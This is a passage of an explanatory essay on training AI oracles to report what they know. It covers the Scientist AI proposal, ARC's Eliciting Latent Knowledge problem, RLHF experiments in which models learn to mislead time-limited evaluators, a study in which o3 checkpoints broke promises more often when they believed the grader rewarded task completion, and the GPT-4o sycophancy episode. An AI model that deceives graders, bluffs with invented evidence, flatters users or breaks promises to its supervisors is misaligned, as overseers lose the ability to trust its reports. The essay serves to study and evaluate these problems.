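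Designers could save part of the method by dividing an explanation into separate claims. An automatic system could check a claim such as "a third of the loans went to one property developer" against the bank's records without a human reader. But the oracle could earn the full reward for a set of true claims that leaves out the one that matters.

They could also isolate a few test readers from the outside world and quiz them on facts that a computer can check. Isolated readers can't start a run on the bank, so the explanation can't come true by causing one. But the reward would still depend on how the explanation affects their minds, and the quiz would miss any misunderstanding its writers hadn't thought of.

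### The Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who leads LawZero's research, has proposed changing what the system learns. In a 2026 blog post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he attributes flattery to training on human approval. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues had already proposed a "Scientist AI", a system without goals of its own that would help researchers and act as a guardrail on AI agents.

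*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed version of the argument. It centres on a predictor that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In LawZero's example, the predictor gives the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" a probability of 0.05.

Before training, another program sorts the data into two forms. It records measurements, the results of computations and proven statements as facts, and almost everything else as something a particular source said at a particular time. A claim on a Flat Earth Society web page enters the data only as a true report that the society made it. The truth of the claim itself is a separate, unobserved variable, and the predictor has to estimate the probability that the claim is true.

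Suppose the predictor starts out 50% sure that a certain bridge is unsafe. An inspector then calls it unsafe, which the inspector would do 90% of the time if it were unsafe and 20% of the time if it weren't. The probability rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or about 82%. A lobbyist for the local ferry company then says the same thing, but he would have said it 90% of the time either way, so the probability stays at 82%. The predictor can therefore give 90% to "the lobbyist will call the bridge unsafe" and 82% to "the bridge is unsafe". A model that only learns to continue text has no separate probability that the claim is true.

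It is hard to ensure that a predictor treats "the bridge is unsafe" as a claim about the bridge, because on most subjects its data contain only what people said. Bengio and colleagues require the system to consider "X is true" as a possible explanation whenever a source asserts X. They expect the variable for "X is true" to track the truth, because one fact can explain reports by many authors in many languages more simply than a separate explanation for each. They present this as an assumption to test, for example by rephrasing or translating a question and checking that the answer stays the same.

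A variable that represented what well-informed people believe could also explain many of those reports and might pass the same checks. It would match the truth about the age of the Earth but could differ from the truth wherever the experts are wrong, which is where an oracle would be most valuable.

### What the predictor would publish

The Scientist AI's training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning developers may not reward or select a version of the predictor based on what happens after it releases an answer. They train it on a fixed set of data, so it would get no reward for causing a bank panic.

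Someone must still decide what to publish about the bank. Bengio and colleagues want a published forecast to remain correct once people have seen it. Both 50% and 99% meet this condition, while the counterfactual oracle's 20% does not. They leave the choice between the two to a separate program with explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with less predicted harm. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) suggests choosing the forecast that commits least about the future. Either rule selects 50%. Publishing that forecast is much better than publishing 99%, but it still more than doubles the bank's risk.

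A guardrail could then stop the release. It compares the predictor's estimates of how likely a listed harm is if the system publishes the forecast and if it stays silent, and withholds the forecast when publishing raises the probability too much. But if depositors know that the oracle usually answers, its silence about one bank might alarm them too. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes silence is the cautious option. The procedure also needs accurate answers to questions of the form "what would happen if you published q?", and Fornasiere and colleagues call getting them an open problem.

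The design can also reward explanations without having a person judge them. A component called the Explainer proposes statements relevant to a question, the predictor estimates how likely each is to be true, and the system uses those estimates to reach its final probability. For the bank, the statements might be that it holds many long-term bonds and that interest rates will rise. Training favours statements that make predictions more accurate, so the Explainer isn't rewarded for pleasing a reader.

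People might still struggle to follow the result, since the statements most useful for prediction could describe a thousand minor correlations. Bengio and colleagues also accept that the predictor's activations could contain beliefs that no statement expresses, so they regard the problem of latent knowledge as only partly solved. Their proposal does more to make answers honest than to show that human language can express everything the system knows.

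### The safety case and the evidence for it

The 2026 paper's main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

The theorem defines R by grouping randomly initialised predictors according to how far their answers are from the ideal ones. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any such group, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

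Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, harm occurs only if a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot wrongly approves 100 risky replies to each of 100 users. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 errors is 10^−20,000.

The striking number depends on the errors being independent, which the theorem doesn't assume. A single mistaken belief, such as that flattery never hurts anyone, could produce most of those errors at once. The paper acknowledges that nobody can directly compute C or R in practice. Researchers could disprove a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors with similar overall error, but failing to find them wouldn't prove the claim. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026)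 points out that the argument also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents that use the predictor as a component.

There is much less experimental evidence. In late November 2026, the one experiment described on LawZero's *Research* page involved existing language models, not a Scientist AI. The researchers disturbed a model's activations at one sentence and asked the model which one. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could easily locate the disturbance, often with perfect accuracy. One kind of disturbance, dropout, is also a training technique, so the researchers discussed whether a model could detect that it was in training. A similar ability would be a problem in a counterfactual oracle if it let the oracle tell which answers would count toward its reward.

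The design could also slow research. Fornasiere and colleagues describe two theories that fit all past observations equally well. A Scientist AI would average their predictions and would have no drive to run the experiment that could distinguish them. People could run the experiment themselves, but that would cause the kind of delay that Gwern expected to give agents an advantage.

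## Worst-case analysis of a reporter that tells people what they would believe

Even a predictor with no goals of its own could hold information that never appears in its answers. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how developers could train such a system to report what it has worked out. They wanted a training method that would work however the system came to represent the world.

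### The vault, the predictor and the reporter

The report's main example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building that guards a diamond. Its sensors and moving parts could stop even a sophisticated thief, but nobody knows how to operate them all, so an AI system does it. The system's central part is the predictor, a model that takes the current camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera would record if the vault took those actions. The system tries many sequences, and people rate the predicted videos. A second model would learn to imitate their ratings. The vault then carries out the sequence whose video looks best.

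People judge each plan by its video because they can't follow the plan itself. A plan might replace the diamond with a glass copy, or slide a photograph of it in front of the lens. The video would look perfect, so the search could choose that plan over one that stops the thief. The owners could install more cameras, but the search would then favour plans that fool all of them. Christiano and colleagues didn't want the diamond's safety to depend on the owners adding cameras faster than their own machine could find ways to fool them.

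The predictor has to account for the photograph, or it would wrongly predict that the screen will show an empty pedestal. So the information the owners need is somewhere in its activations. The report proposes adding a reporter, another part of the network that reads those activations and answers questions in words. If the owners ask whether the diamond is still on the pedestal and the answer is no, they can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would work.

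Developers could train the reporter on easy cases. They would let a much weaker AI run the vault, so that any theft or tampering is obvious on the video, and ask people what happened. They would then adjust the reporter until it gave the same answers, and hope that it would still answer honestly when people can't tell what happened.

### Two networks of concepts

To test this hope on paper, Christiano and colleagues supposed that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets, which are diagrams of variables with arrows showing which ones depend on which. In the owners' net, an arrow might run from "a thief gets in" to "the diamond is gone", and another from there to "the pedestal looks empty on the screen". The image on the screen also depends on a fourth variable, "someone has faked the picture".

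Suppose the owners believe that thieves succeed one time in ten, and that one successful thief in a hundred fakes the picture. They watch a video in which the diamond sits on its pedestal. For them, the probability of a theft is

(0.1 × 0.01) / (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9) ≈ 0.001

so they conclude that the diamond is safe. The predictor may have worked out that this particular thief does fake the picture, and its own net would then put the probability near 1.

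The predictor's net may contain none of the owners' variables. It might have one variable for each point in the building, whose value is the material at that point. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could connect such a net to human questions. The direct translator computes

answer = T(z)

where z is everything the predictor has worked out and T converts it into human concepts. To say where the diamond is, the direct translator finds the points that contain diamond and checks whether they lie inside the vault. The human simulator computes

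answer = H(v, a)

where v is the predicted video, a is the sequence of actions and H is what a person would conclude from those two things. It ignores the rest of z. The direct translator gives people the answer they should believe, given the predictor's knowledge, while the human simulator gives them the answer they would have reached anyway.

### A thousand clear cases and a hundred hidden thefts

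An invented example shows why training might not separate a reporter that tells people what it knows from one that tells them what they would believe. Developers collect 1,000 cases that people can judge correctly from the video. In 700 of them the diamond stays where it is, and in 300 a thief carries it off in full view. Later the vault's full AI takes over, and in 100 cases its plan loses the diamond while the screen still shows it.

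| | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in the 1,000 clear cases | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| True answers in the 100 hidden thefts | 100 | 0 |
| Hidden thefts in which viewers of the video would mark the answer correct | 0 | 100 |

Both reporters match every label in the clear cases, so they get the same training score. Training will produce whichever one is easier for the method to find, and Christiano and colleagues saw no way to be sure in advance which that would be. Adding the hidden thefts to the training data, with labels from the same viewers, would make matters worse by rewarding the false answers.

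Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that a feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the system's behaviour can't be guaranteed to produce an honest system, even when all the feedback is correct. An honest system and one that predicts the evaluation can be equally capable, and such a strategy provides no basis for choosing between them. In one of their examples, an AI answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Developers can score its answers about rainfall against the reports, but nobody measured the sunshine, so no score can depend directly on whether the sun was out.

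The theorem is about certainty, not how often training would produce the dishonest system, and it doesn't cover methods that examine a system's internal workings. According to Friedl and colleagues, it does apply to systems that aren't agents, including Bengio's Scientist AI. They assume that the system and its developers have the same name for every variable, so the tie would remain even if no concept needed translating.

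### When people mislabel two cases in a hundred

Labelling errors can break the tie so that training favours the wrong reporter, the human simulator. Suppose people mislabel 20 of the 1,000 clear cases because a reflection on the glass makes an empty pedestal look occupied. In those cases, the direct translator correctly reports that the diamond is gone, so it matches only 980 labels. The human simulator predicts that the reflection will mislead people, so it matches all 1,000.

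Even one such mistake matters in principle. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) points out that with a single wrong label, "tell the truth" no longer fits the whole list, while "say what the questioner thinks is true" still does. But the mistake has to follow a pattern. If a tired labeller had pressed the wrong button at random in 20 cases, neither reporter could have predicted which ones, and both would have matched about 980 labels.

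Christiano and colleagues were fairly optimistic that such errors could be made rare. Developers could penalise an answer only when people are confident that another is clearly better. A second AI could point out how a label might be wrong, so that people withhold judgement in doubtful cases. Developers could also recheck the few labels that influence the reporter most. Christiano and colleagues suggest that with enough care, people might get down to one error in a billion. They give no measurements to support that figure, and even careful people tend to repeat mistakes that come from a shared blind spot, such as the reflection.

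Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tested another remedy on a small scale. A language model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. In each training example they told the model how suggestible its grader was, and after training they told it that the grader wasn't suggestible at all. During training it earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for accepting one, depending on how suggestible the grader was. Models trained without the descriptions later accepted 47.9% of wrong answers, and those trained with them accepted 21.6%. The 21.6% is an average of widely varying results, since the model learned to respond to the description in six of the nine training runs but not in the other three.

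These researchers had programmed their grader, so they knew exactly how it made mistakes, whereas the vault's owners wouldn't know which of their labels were wrong. A human simulator could also respond to the words "perfect grader" by simulating a more careful person, who would still miss a theft that no person could see.

### Better labels and the cost of explanation

Christiano and colleagues looked for better methods by playing a game. A "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker" describes a possible world in which that method would fail. This world can be unlikely as long as it is consistent, but the reporter must give a definitely wrong answer to a plain question that it understands, even though the predictor has the right answer. A dispute over whether a cracked diamond is still a diamond wouldn't count.

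One builder strategy is to get labels from someone who knows more than the viewers. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the viewers and records what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits one, while a viewer checks three others and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this viewer would also find nothing wrong, which contradicts the operator's label, as the builder intended. The breaker responds with a reporter that simulates a viewer who checks all one hundred. This reporter does as well as the direct translator on every case the operator can create, but it still misses an attack based on physics that no person knows.

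People might learn the missing physics with the help of other AI systems, which could run experiments, propose theories and explain the results. There are proposals for keeping these systems honest, including debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Christiano and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that these proposals work, but worried that the explanations would take too much computation. Developers who needed a hundred times as much computation to explain the vault's AI as to train it would lose out to rivals who skipped the explanations. The report therefore allows a method to add only a little to the computation that the original system needs, and with so little extra, people may never understand as much as the predictor does.

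Prediction may take fewer resources to learn than explanation because gradient descent, the procedure that trains a network, makes small corrections that only have to reduce the error, while scientists change their theories in ways that other people can follow. Christiano and colleagues compared a more powerful future version of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, with a model that could break down and explain why a particular protein folds as it does. They thought it very plausible that the explaining model would take significantly more resources to train. Biologists could then have excellent predictions from networks they otherwise barely understood.

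This is an intuition, and the report doesn't estimate the size of the gap, which probably differs between subjects. Newton's explanation of the planets' orbits is much shorter than a table of their positions, and it made those positions easier to predict. But the breaker needs only one subject in which the predictor is ahead of human understanding. A reporter that simulates the best-informed people the budget can produce would match all their labels but miss any theft that relies on something they haven't learned.

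### When the best concepts include no diamond

People could also try to adopt the predictor's concepts directly. A speculative method called imitative generalisation searches for the change to the human net that lets people, with AI help, make the best predictions. If the search is as effective as gradient descent, people get concepts as good as the predictor's and can use them to label even the hardest cases.

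But the search selects only for better predictions of the video, and the net that predicts best may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber". People who adopted it could predict the colour of every pixel without being able to tell whether the diamond was in the vault.

Christiano and colleagues call matching an AI's concepts to people's "ontology identification". Their simplest example of a mismatch is an AI that models the world as atoms, while people think in terms of solid objects. The AI's concepts could also be higher-level than people's. For example, a system might make long-term forecasts about a society from principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual wants. They worried most about messy mismatches, in which the network's internal steps correspond to nothing a person would recognise as a concept.

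They thought the task might still be possible. Suppose aliens gave us the program that runs our universe, with a viewer that shows us walking around inside it. We might find the part that represents diamonds far sooner than we could have written the program, and the right match might be obvious once we saw it. But the report asks for a procedure for recognising the right match in any net that people might be given. Without one, developers would have to search for the match using human labels, which the human simulator also fits.

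The report's goal is also narrower than putting all of an AI's knowledge in human terms. The goal is only to get correct answers to questions that already make sense to people. In one example, ten guests fall ill after a party in a world where people blame influenza on miasma, or bad air, but the AI knows about viruses. Christiano and colleagues would accept "miasma" as the reporter's explanation, as long as it doesn't give the same explanation when somebody has poisoned the guests. Such a reporter would reveal a poisoning, but it wouldn't teach anyone about viruses, which might be what a doctor most wants from an oracle.

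### Penalties on the wrong kind of reporter

If labels can't separate the two reporters, developers could look at how each one works. They would train the reporter to minimise

E + λC

where E is the share of labels it misses, C is some cost of its internal workings and λ sets how much that cost counts. With perfect labels E is zero for both reporters, so the cheaper one wins. With the 20 labels that the reflection spoiled, the direct translator wins only if its advantage in λC is greater than 0.02.

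An obvious way to discourage human simulation is to penalise complex reporters, but with a large enough predictor, this penalty favours the human simulator. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, but that model stays the same size as the predictor grows. A direct translator needs only a mapping from the predictor's concepts to human ones, and this mapping grows with the predictor. A short definition of "diamond" may be enough if the predictor represents solid objects, but if it represents the fields that make up atoms, the definition has to rebuild several layers of physics.

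A penalty on computation time has a similar weakness. The direct translator can look up what the predictor has already computed, while the human simulator has to reason through the human net for each case. But in a predictor with 10^13 variables, answering almost any question might mean reading a great many of them. Christiano and colleagues still considered the penalty one of the more hopeful ideas. It could work if developers found training questions that make simulating a person slow enough. Very hard questions, such as what an encrypted message says, might not help, because the direct translator might be unable to answer them either.

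Developers could also penalise a reporter for reading variables that the predictor computes late. The predictor computes what happens to the diamond first and produces the video last, so a reporter that needs the video must read to the end of the computation. The breaker imagines a thief who first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond permanently, and who will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the predictor has computed the rigging, it can predict with certainty that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the thief will take it. A reporter can avoid the penalty by stopping at that point and answering "safe".

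Another test checks whether a reporter depends on its own predictor. Astral Codex Ten compares it to testing a suspect Chinese translator with a recording in Japanese or Klingon. An honest translator would get stuck, but a fraud would carry on fluently. Similarly, a direct translator should produce gibberish when developers swap in a different predictor. A human simulator could pass this test by checking which predictor it is attached to and producing gibberish if it isn't the usual one.

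The most intricate penalty compares answers across many cases. Suppose a harmless-looking action, such as repeatedly reading the same part of the computer's memory, often helps to corrupt the camera. Whenever the action occurs, the predictor gives tampering a 49% chance and a successful defence of the diamond a 1% chance, so the screen shows a safe diamond about half the time. People don't know what the action does, so when they see the diamond on the screen, they consider tampering and a successful defence equally likely, and once they accept one explanation they no longer need the other.

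Over many cases, a human simulator would therefore report tampering about 25% of the time, a safe diamond about 25% of the time and both hardly ever. Two unrelated events with those frequencies would coincide about 6% of the time. The direct translator reports tampering 49% of the time, a safe diamond 1% of the time and both about 0.5% of the time, as expected for unrelated events. Developers could penalise the human simulator for reporting both so rarely.

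A more elaborate bad reporter could start with what people would believe and then edit its answers until the pattern disappears. To do that, it would have to learn where people go wrong, which it could do using a model only twice the size of the human net. Running that model takes little compute compared with running a predictor a trillion times as large. Christiano and colleagues called their argument far from conclusive, and thought that some consistency check might still give honest answers a large advantage.

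### The prize contest

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited outsiders to propose training methods. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for a method that survived every counterexample published so far, even if a new counterexample could defeat it. ARC suspected that better data alone would never be enough and that a solution would have to examine the model's internal structure.

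The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, a total of $274,000. Nobody received the top prize. Most entries explored approaches that ARC had also considered, which could mean that few good ideas remain or that the entrants all started from the same report.

One prize-winning idea was to require a reporter's answers to change smoothly as the world changes. Suppose a thief puts up a screen in front of the camera, taking one second on the first attempt and halving the time on each attempt after that. By the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames of the video. The diamond disappears every time, and the direct translator always says so, but the human simulator switches abruptly from "gone" to "safe" on the tenth attempt. However, developers would have to measure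 how much the world has changed from the predictor's activations, which might not change smoothly either. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, inserting the word "not" barely alters a sentence but makes it describe a very different world.

In the most common kind of winning entry, a second AI performs a task using the reporter's answers, and the reporter gets more reward when those answers are useful. The human simulator's answers should be less useful because they leave out most of what the predictor knows. ARC's counterexample is a reporter that hides a code in its choice of words. Developers can block this by allowing only short, consistent answers, but the reporter could then hide the code in details that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon.

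### How much a worst case proves

A counterexample in this game shows only that a failure is possible. Astral Codex Ten warns that many of the objections will seem speculative or bizarre, and says the report admits this. Some require several unusual conditions at once, such as a predictor that is enormous but has a shorter description than the human net. Rejecting every method that could fail in some imaginable case might leave none to use, just as an engineer who rejected every bridge that some imaginable earthquake could destroy would never build one.

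Christiano and colleagues defend the strict standard because a method that works for human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, with little warning and little time to replace it. They can also test an idea on paper much faster than in an experiment. These are good reasons to search for solutions this way, but they aren't evidence that the failures are likely. The strongest part of the analysis is the argument that the two reporters score equally well in training, because it follows from how people produce the labels and needs no special assumptions about the predictor. The arguments against particular penalties are weaker.

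Real models may also share more concepts with people than the picture of an AI that thinks in atoms suggests, and the report accepts that large language models might think mostly in human concepts. Researchers can look for such concepts with probes, small classifiers that read facts from a model's activations. If a predictor already represents diamonds as diamonds, the direct translator's dictionary is short and takes little computation to use. However, a system that has learned from human writing also has a good model of what people believe, and a reporter could reuse that model instead of building its own. Shared concepts therefore reduce the computation both reporters need. They make it more likely that an AI could put its knowledge in human terms, but they don't settle whether it would do so honestly.

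A reporter could also fail without dishonesty or a simulated person. In mathematical logic, any consistent set of sentences is true under some interpretation of its words, and usually under many. The labels are sentences about the vault, and developers train the reporter to interpret the predictor's activations so that those sentences come out true. With 1,000 cases and 4,000 activations for each, some weighted sum of the activations will almost always reproduce every label, even if the developers chose the labels by tossing a coin. A reporter built on such a sum might use "diamond" for a quantity that has nothing to do with diamonds.

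Extra cases and a preference for simple readings would rule out many of these accidental matches. A more direct check is to alter the predictor's state and see what else changes. Abram Demski won a prize in ARC's contest for proposing such a check. Developers make the smallest change to the predictor's state that switches the reporter's answer to one question, rerun the later part of the computation, and ask the reporter other questions. If the altered quantity represents the diamond, switching the answer to "gone" should normally also empty the pedestal in the predicted video.

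### From the reporter to explanations of networks

In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution is possible at about 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. ARC has since moved on from the problem in its original form. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, says the problem made sense as philosophy but was hard to turn into experiments on current models. By then ARC had organised its work around what it calls the matching sampling principle.

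Developers usually estimate a network's average behaviour by running it on a sample of inputs. The principle holds that, for networks with random weights, some method of analysing the weights can do at least as well for the same effort. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has found a method that beats sampling for one simple type of network, and has started a public contest with AIcrowd to improve on it. Such a method may never rely on unexamined inputs resembling the examined ones. In the vault example, a thousand true answers in clear cases would not count as evidence about the hundred hidden thefts.

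In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Michael Winer, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes the wider plan. ARC hopes to monitor a network throughout its training, identify each new piece of structure as it forms, and use this to estimate how often the finished network would cause a catastrophe. An optional part of the plan, mechanistic anomaly detection, comes closest to the original aim. It would flag outputs that look good for the wrong reasons, as a faked video does. Winer can't say how it would work and reports that it is "mostly on the back burner". He considers the most neglected part of the plan to be the question of what to align an AI to, which includes how to reward a system for making the world better rather than for making its user think it has.

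Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes two bets behind the plan. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour in the first place, which he thinks is less than 50% likely. The AlphaFold comparison raised the opposite possibility, that explaining could be far harder than predicting.

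The explanations he now has in mind would go into a program that estimates a network's behaviour, so people might not be able to read them. These explanations could reveal that a model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training, and developers could use that finding to correct the model. The explanations wouldn't by themselves put the model's knowledge into words.

One critic, in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, doubts that the search for explanations would reliably cover a model's hidden scheming, which contributes nothing to its performance in training. A researcher who had recently returned to ARC replied in 2026 that ARC had much clearer answers to most such questions than a year earlier, though perhaps not more comforting ones. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks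 that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

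## Training experiments in which people grade the answers

Christiano and colleagues couldn't determine by theory alone whether training would produce a direct translator or a human simulator. Developers of language models face a similar uncertainty whenever they train on graded answers, and several groups have measured the results of such training.

### When approval and truth come apart

Suppose a model answers a share t of its questions truthfully. Graders approve a share a of the true answers and a share b of the false ones. A reward for truth would average t, but a reward for approval averages

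at + b(1 − t)

Training can raise this score by making more answers true, which adds a − b per unit increase in t, or by making false answers more convincing, which adds 1 − t per unit increase in b.

On easy questions, a model gains more approval by improving its accuracy than by getting more of its false answers approved. Suppose 90% of its answers are true, and graders approve 95% of the true answers and 10% of the false ones. Raising accuracy by five percentage points adds 4.25 points to overall approval, while raising the approval rate for false answers by five points adds only half a point. On hard questions, getting more false answers approved can add more. If 50% of the answers are true, and graders approve 70% of the true answers and 50% of the false ones, five points of accuracy add one point of overall approval, while a five-point rise in the approval rate for false answers adds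 2.5.

If graders can't tell true answers from false ones, they reward both equally, and greater accuracy earns no extra reward. This would normally be the case for an oracle AI that knew far more than its graders. Where the truth sounds implausible, graders could even reward true answers less than false ones, and training would then discourage accuracy.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish between correctness, the ratings that hurried people give, and the automatic score that stands in for those ratings during training. When a model exploits only the automatic score, people tend to notice. For example, one summariser rewarded for a simple measure of similarity to reference summaries produced text that people could barely read. A trick that raises both the automatic score and people's ratings is more worrying.

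### Three minutes to check an answer

Wen and colleagues tested whether an ordinary training procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (the "RLHF" in their title), would teach a model such tricks. They chose two tasks with known correct answers. In the reading task, the model picked one of two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all its tests, 34 on average.

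The researchers trained small models, with 7 billion parameters, on three automatic scores. One reward model for the reading task imitated people's verdicts on similar arguments. Another learned general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, the model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study typically wrote only two or three simple tests.

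Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer to the reading questions, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. They earned more money for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

| | Reading, reward from verdicts on arguments | Reading, reward from general preferences | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
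| Share of verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong answers that evaluators approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. In the first, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't making less effort. But the trained model's programs were harder to read, so the students relied on their tests, which wrong programs often passed. In one case, a program from the trained model passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem failed the student's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

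In the reading task, the untrained model's bad arguments were often easy to spot, for instance because they started in favour of answer A and ended in favour of B. After training, the model argued consistently for the wrong answer and backed it with invented statistics or selective quotations.

Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding correct answers. Accuracy rose, and evaluators approved far fewer wrong answers than after the other training. But on the reading task the explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often marked themselves unsure. This is also a problem for an oracle, because rewarding true answers does not teach a model to explain them.

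### What the model and its grader could not see

A replication attempt found serious problems with the reading experiment. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, reports that the training code cut each story off after about 480 tokens. They estimate that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the story.

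When these critics reran the original code, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. They then switched to a newer model, gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they used the newer model but cut the story as in the original experiment, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

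They tested only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the study with people. The programming task had a milder version of the same fault, since the code shortened about a third of the problems. Wen and colleagues told the critics that they had limited the information by design, because real evaluators can't check long documents either. That describes the evaluators fairly, since a person reading 250 words a minute gets through about a fifth of such a passage in three minutes. But it doesn't explain why the model shouldn't see the story, and the paper never mentioned the cuts.

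The model couldn't have known the answers to most of the reading questions, so the original experiment is evidence that it learned to bluff rather than to hide knowledge. The corrected run shows that the same kind of training can reward truth when the grader has the evidence. Neither group tested the situation an oracle would be in, where the model has read the story and the grader hasn't.

### Which side a model takes when its grader and its users disagree

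A model that aims at its grader's score and one that does what its developers intended can earn identical rewards, like the two reporters in the vault. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments that changed what models had learned about their graders, to tell the two apart. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied coding tasks, where the grader is usually an automatic program.

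They took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. The first copy read that OpenAI's grader gives higher marks for one way of building a list in Python, while users prefer another. The second copy read the reverse. Both then wrote ordinary code, and the researchers computed

gap = R(grader prefers f) − R(users prefer f)

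where f is a style, R is how often the copy uses it, and the other party always prefers the alternative. If the first copy uses f in 90% of its programs and the second in 20%, the gap is 70 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed its users would have a negative gap.

Telling the model about these preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but capable models often recognise such a prompt as a test. The opposing preferences were also necessary. In early trials with only one party, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted that style.

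The method usually gave the right result on models that the researchers had trained to please a particular party. However, a model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training rather than to the measurement, but it leaves some doubt about small measured gaps.

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at different stages of one training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. Their choices between parties other than the grader changed much less. The shift toward the grader was clear on short programming problems but mixed on some other tasks, including realistic multi-step coding.

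The same researchers also tested the model's honesty. It had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing the task. Some copies had read that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others had read the opposite.

| Share of runs in which the model broke its promise | Early version | Late version |
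|---|---|---|
| Documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Documents described a grader that rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |

The late version was either the most or the least honest, depending on what it had read about its grader. Anyone who tested it only under the second condition would have seen it keep its word 91% of the time and might have trusted it. Another test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

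These results don't show how the o3 that OpenAI released would behave, since that model had safety training. The documents also described situations much like the promise test. But the danger for an oracle is that if it tells the truth because it expects a grader to reward truth, its answers to questions that no grader can check depend on what it expects the grader to accept.

### Agreeing with the user

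Sycophancy is agreeing with the user at the expense of truth. In the best-known case, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in late April 2025 and withdrew the update after users complained that the model had become fawning. In its first statement, quoted in a forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company called the answers "overly supportive but disingenuous" and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

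According to a longer account from OpenAI, the update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changes to memory, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the update. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but their instructions covered tone and style, not sycophancy. Comparisons with real users, whose clicks had also helped train the update, came out well and persuaded the model's developer to launch it.

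The critics of Wen and colleagues accept this case as evidence that training on feedback can mislead people in practice. They distinguish it from training on the judgements of paid annotators, who are given instructions and have less reason to favour flattering answers.

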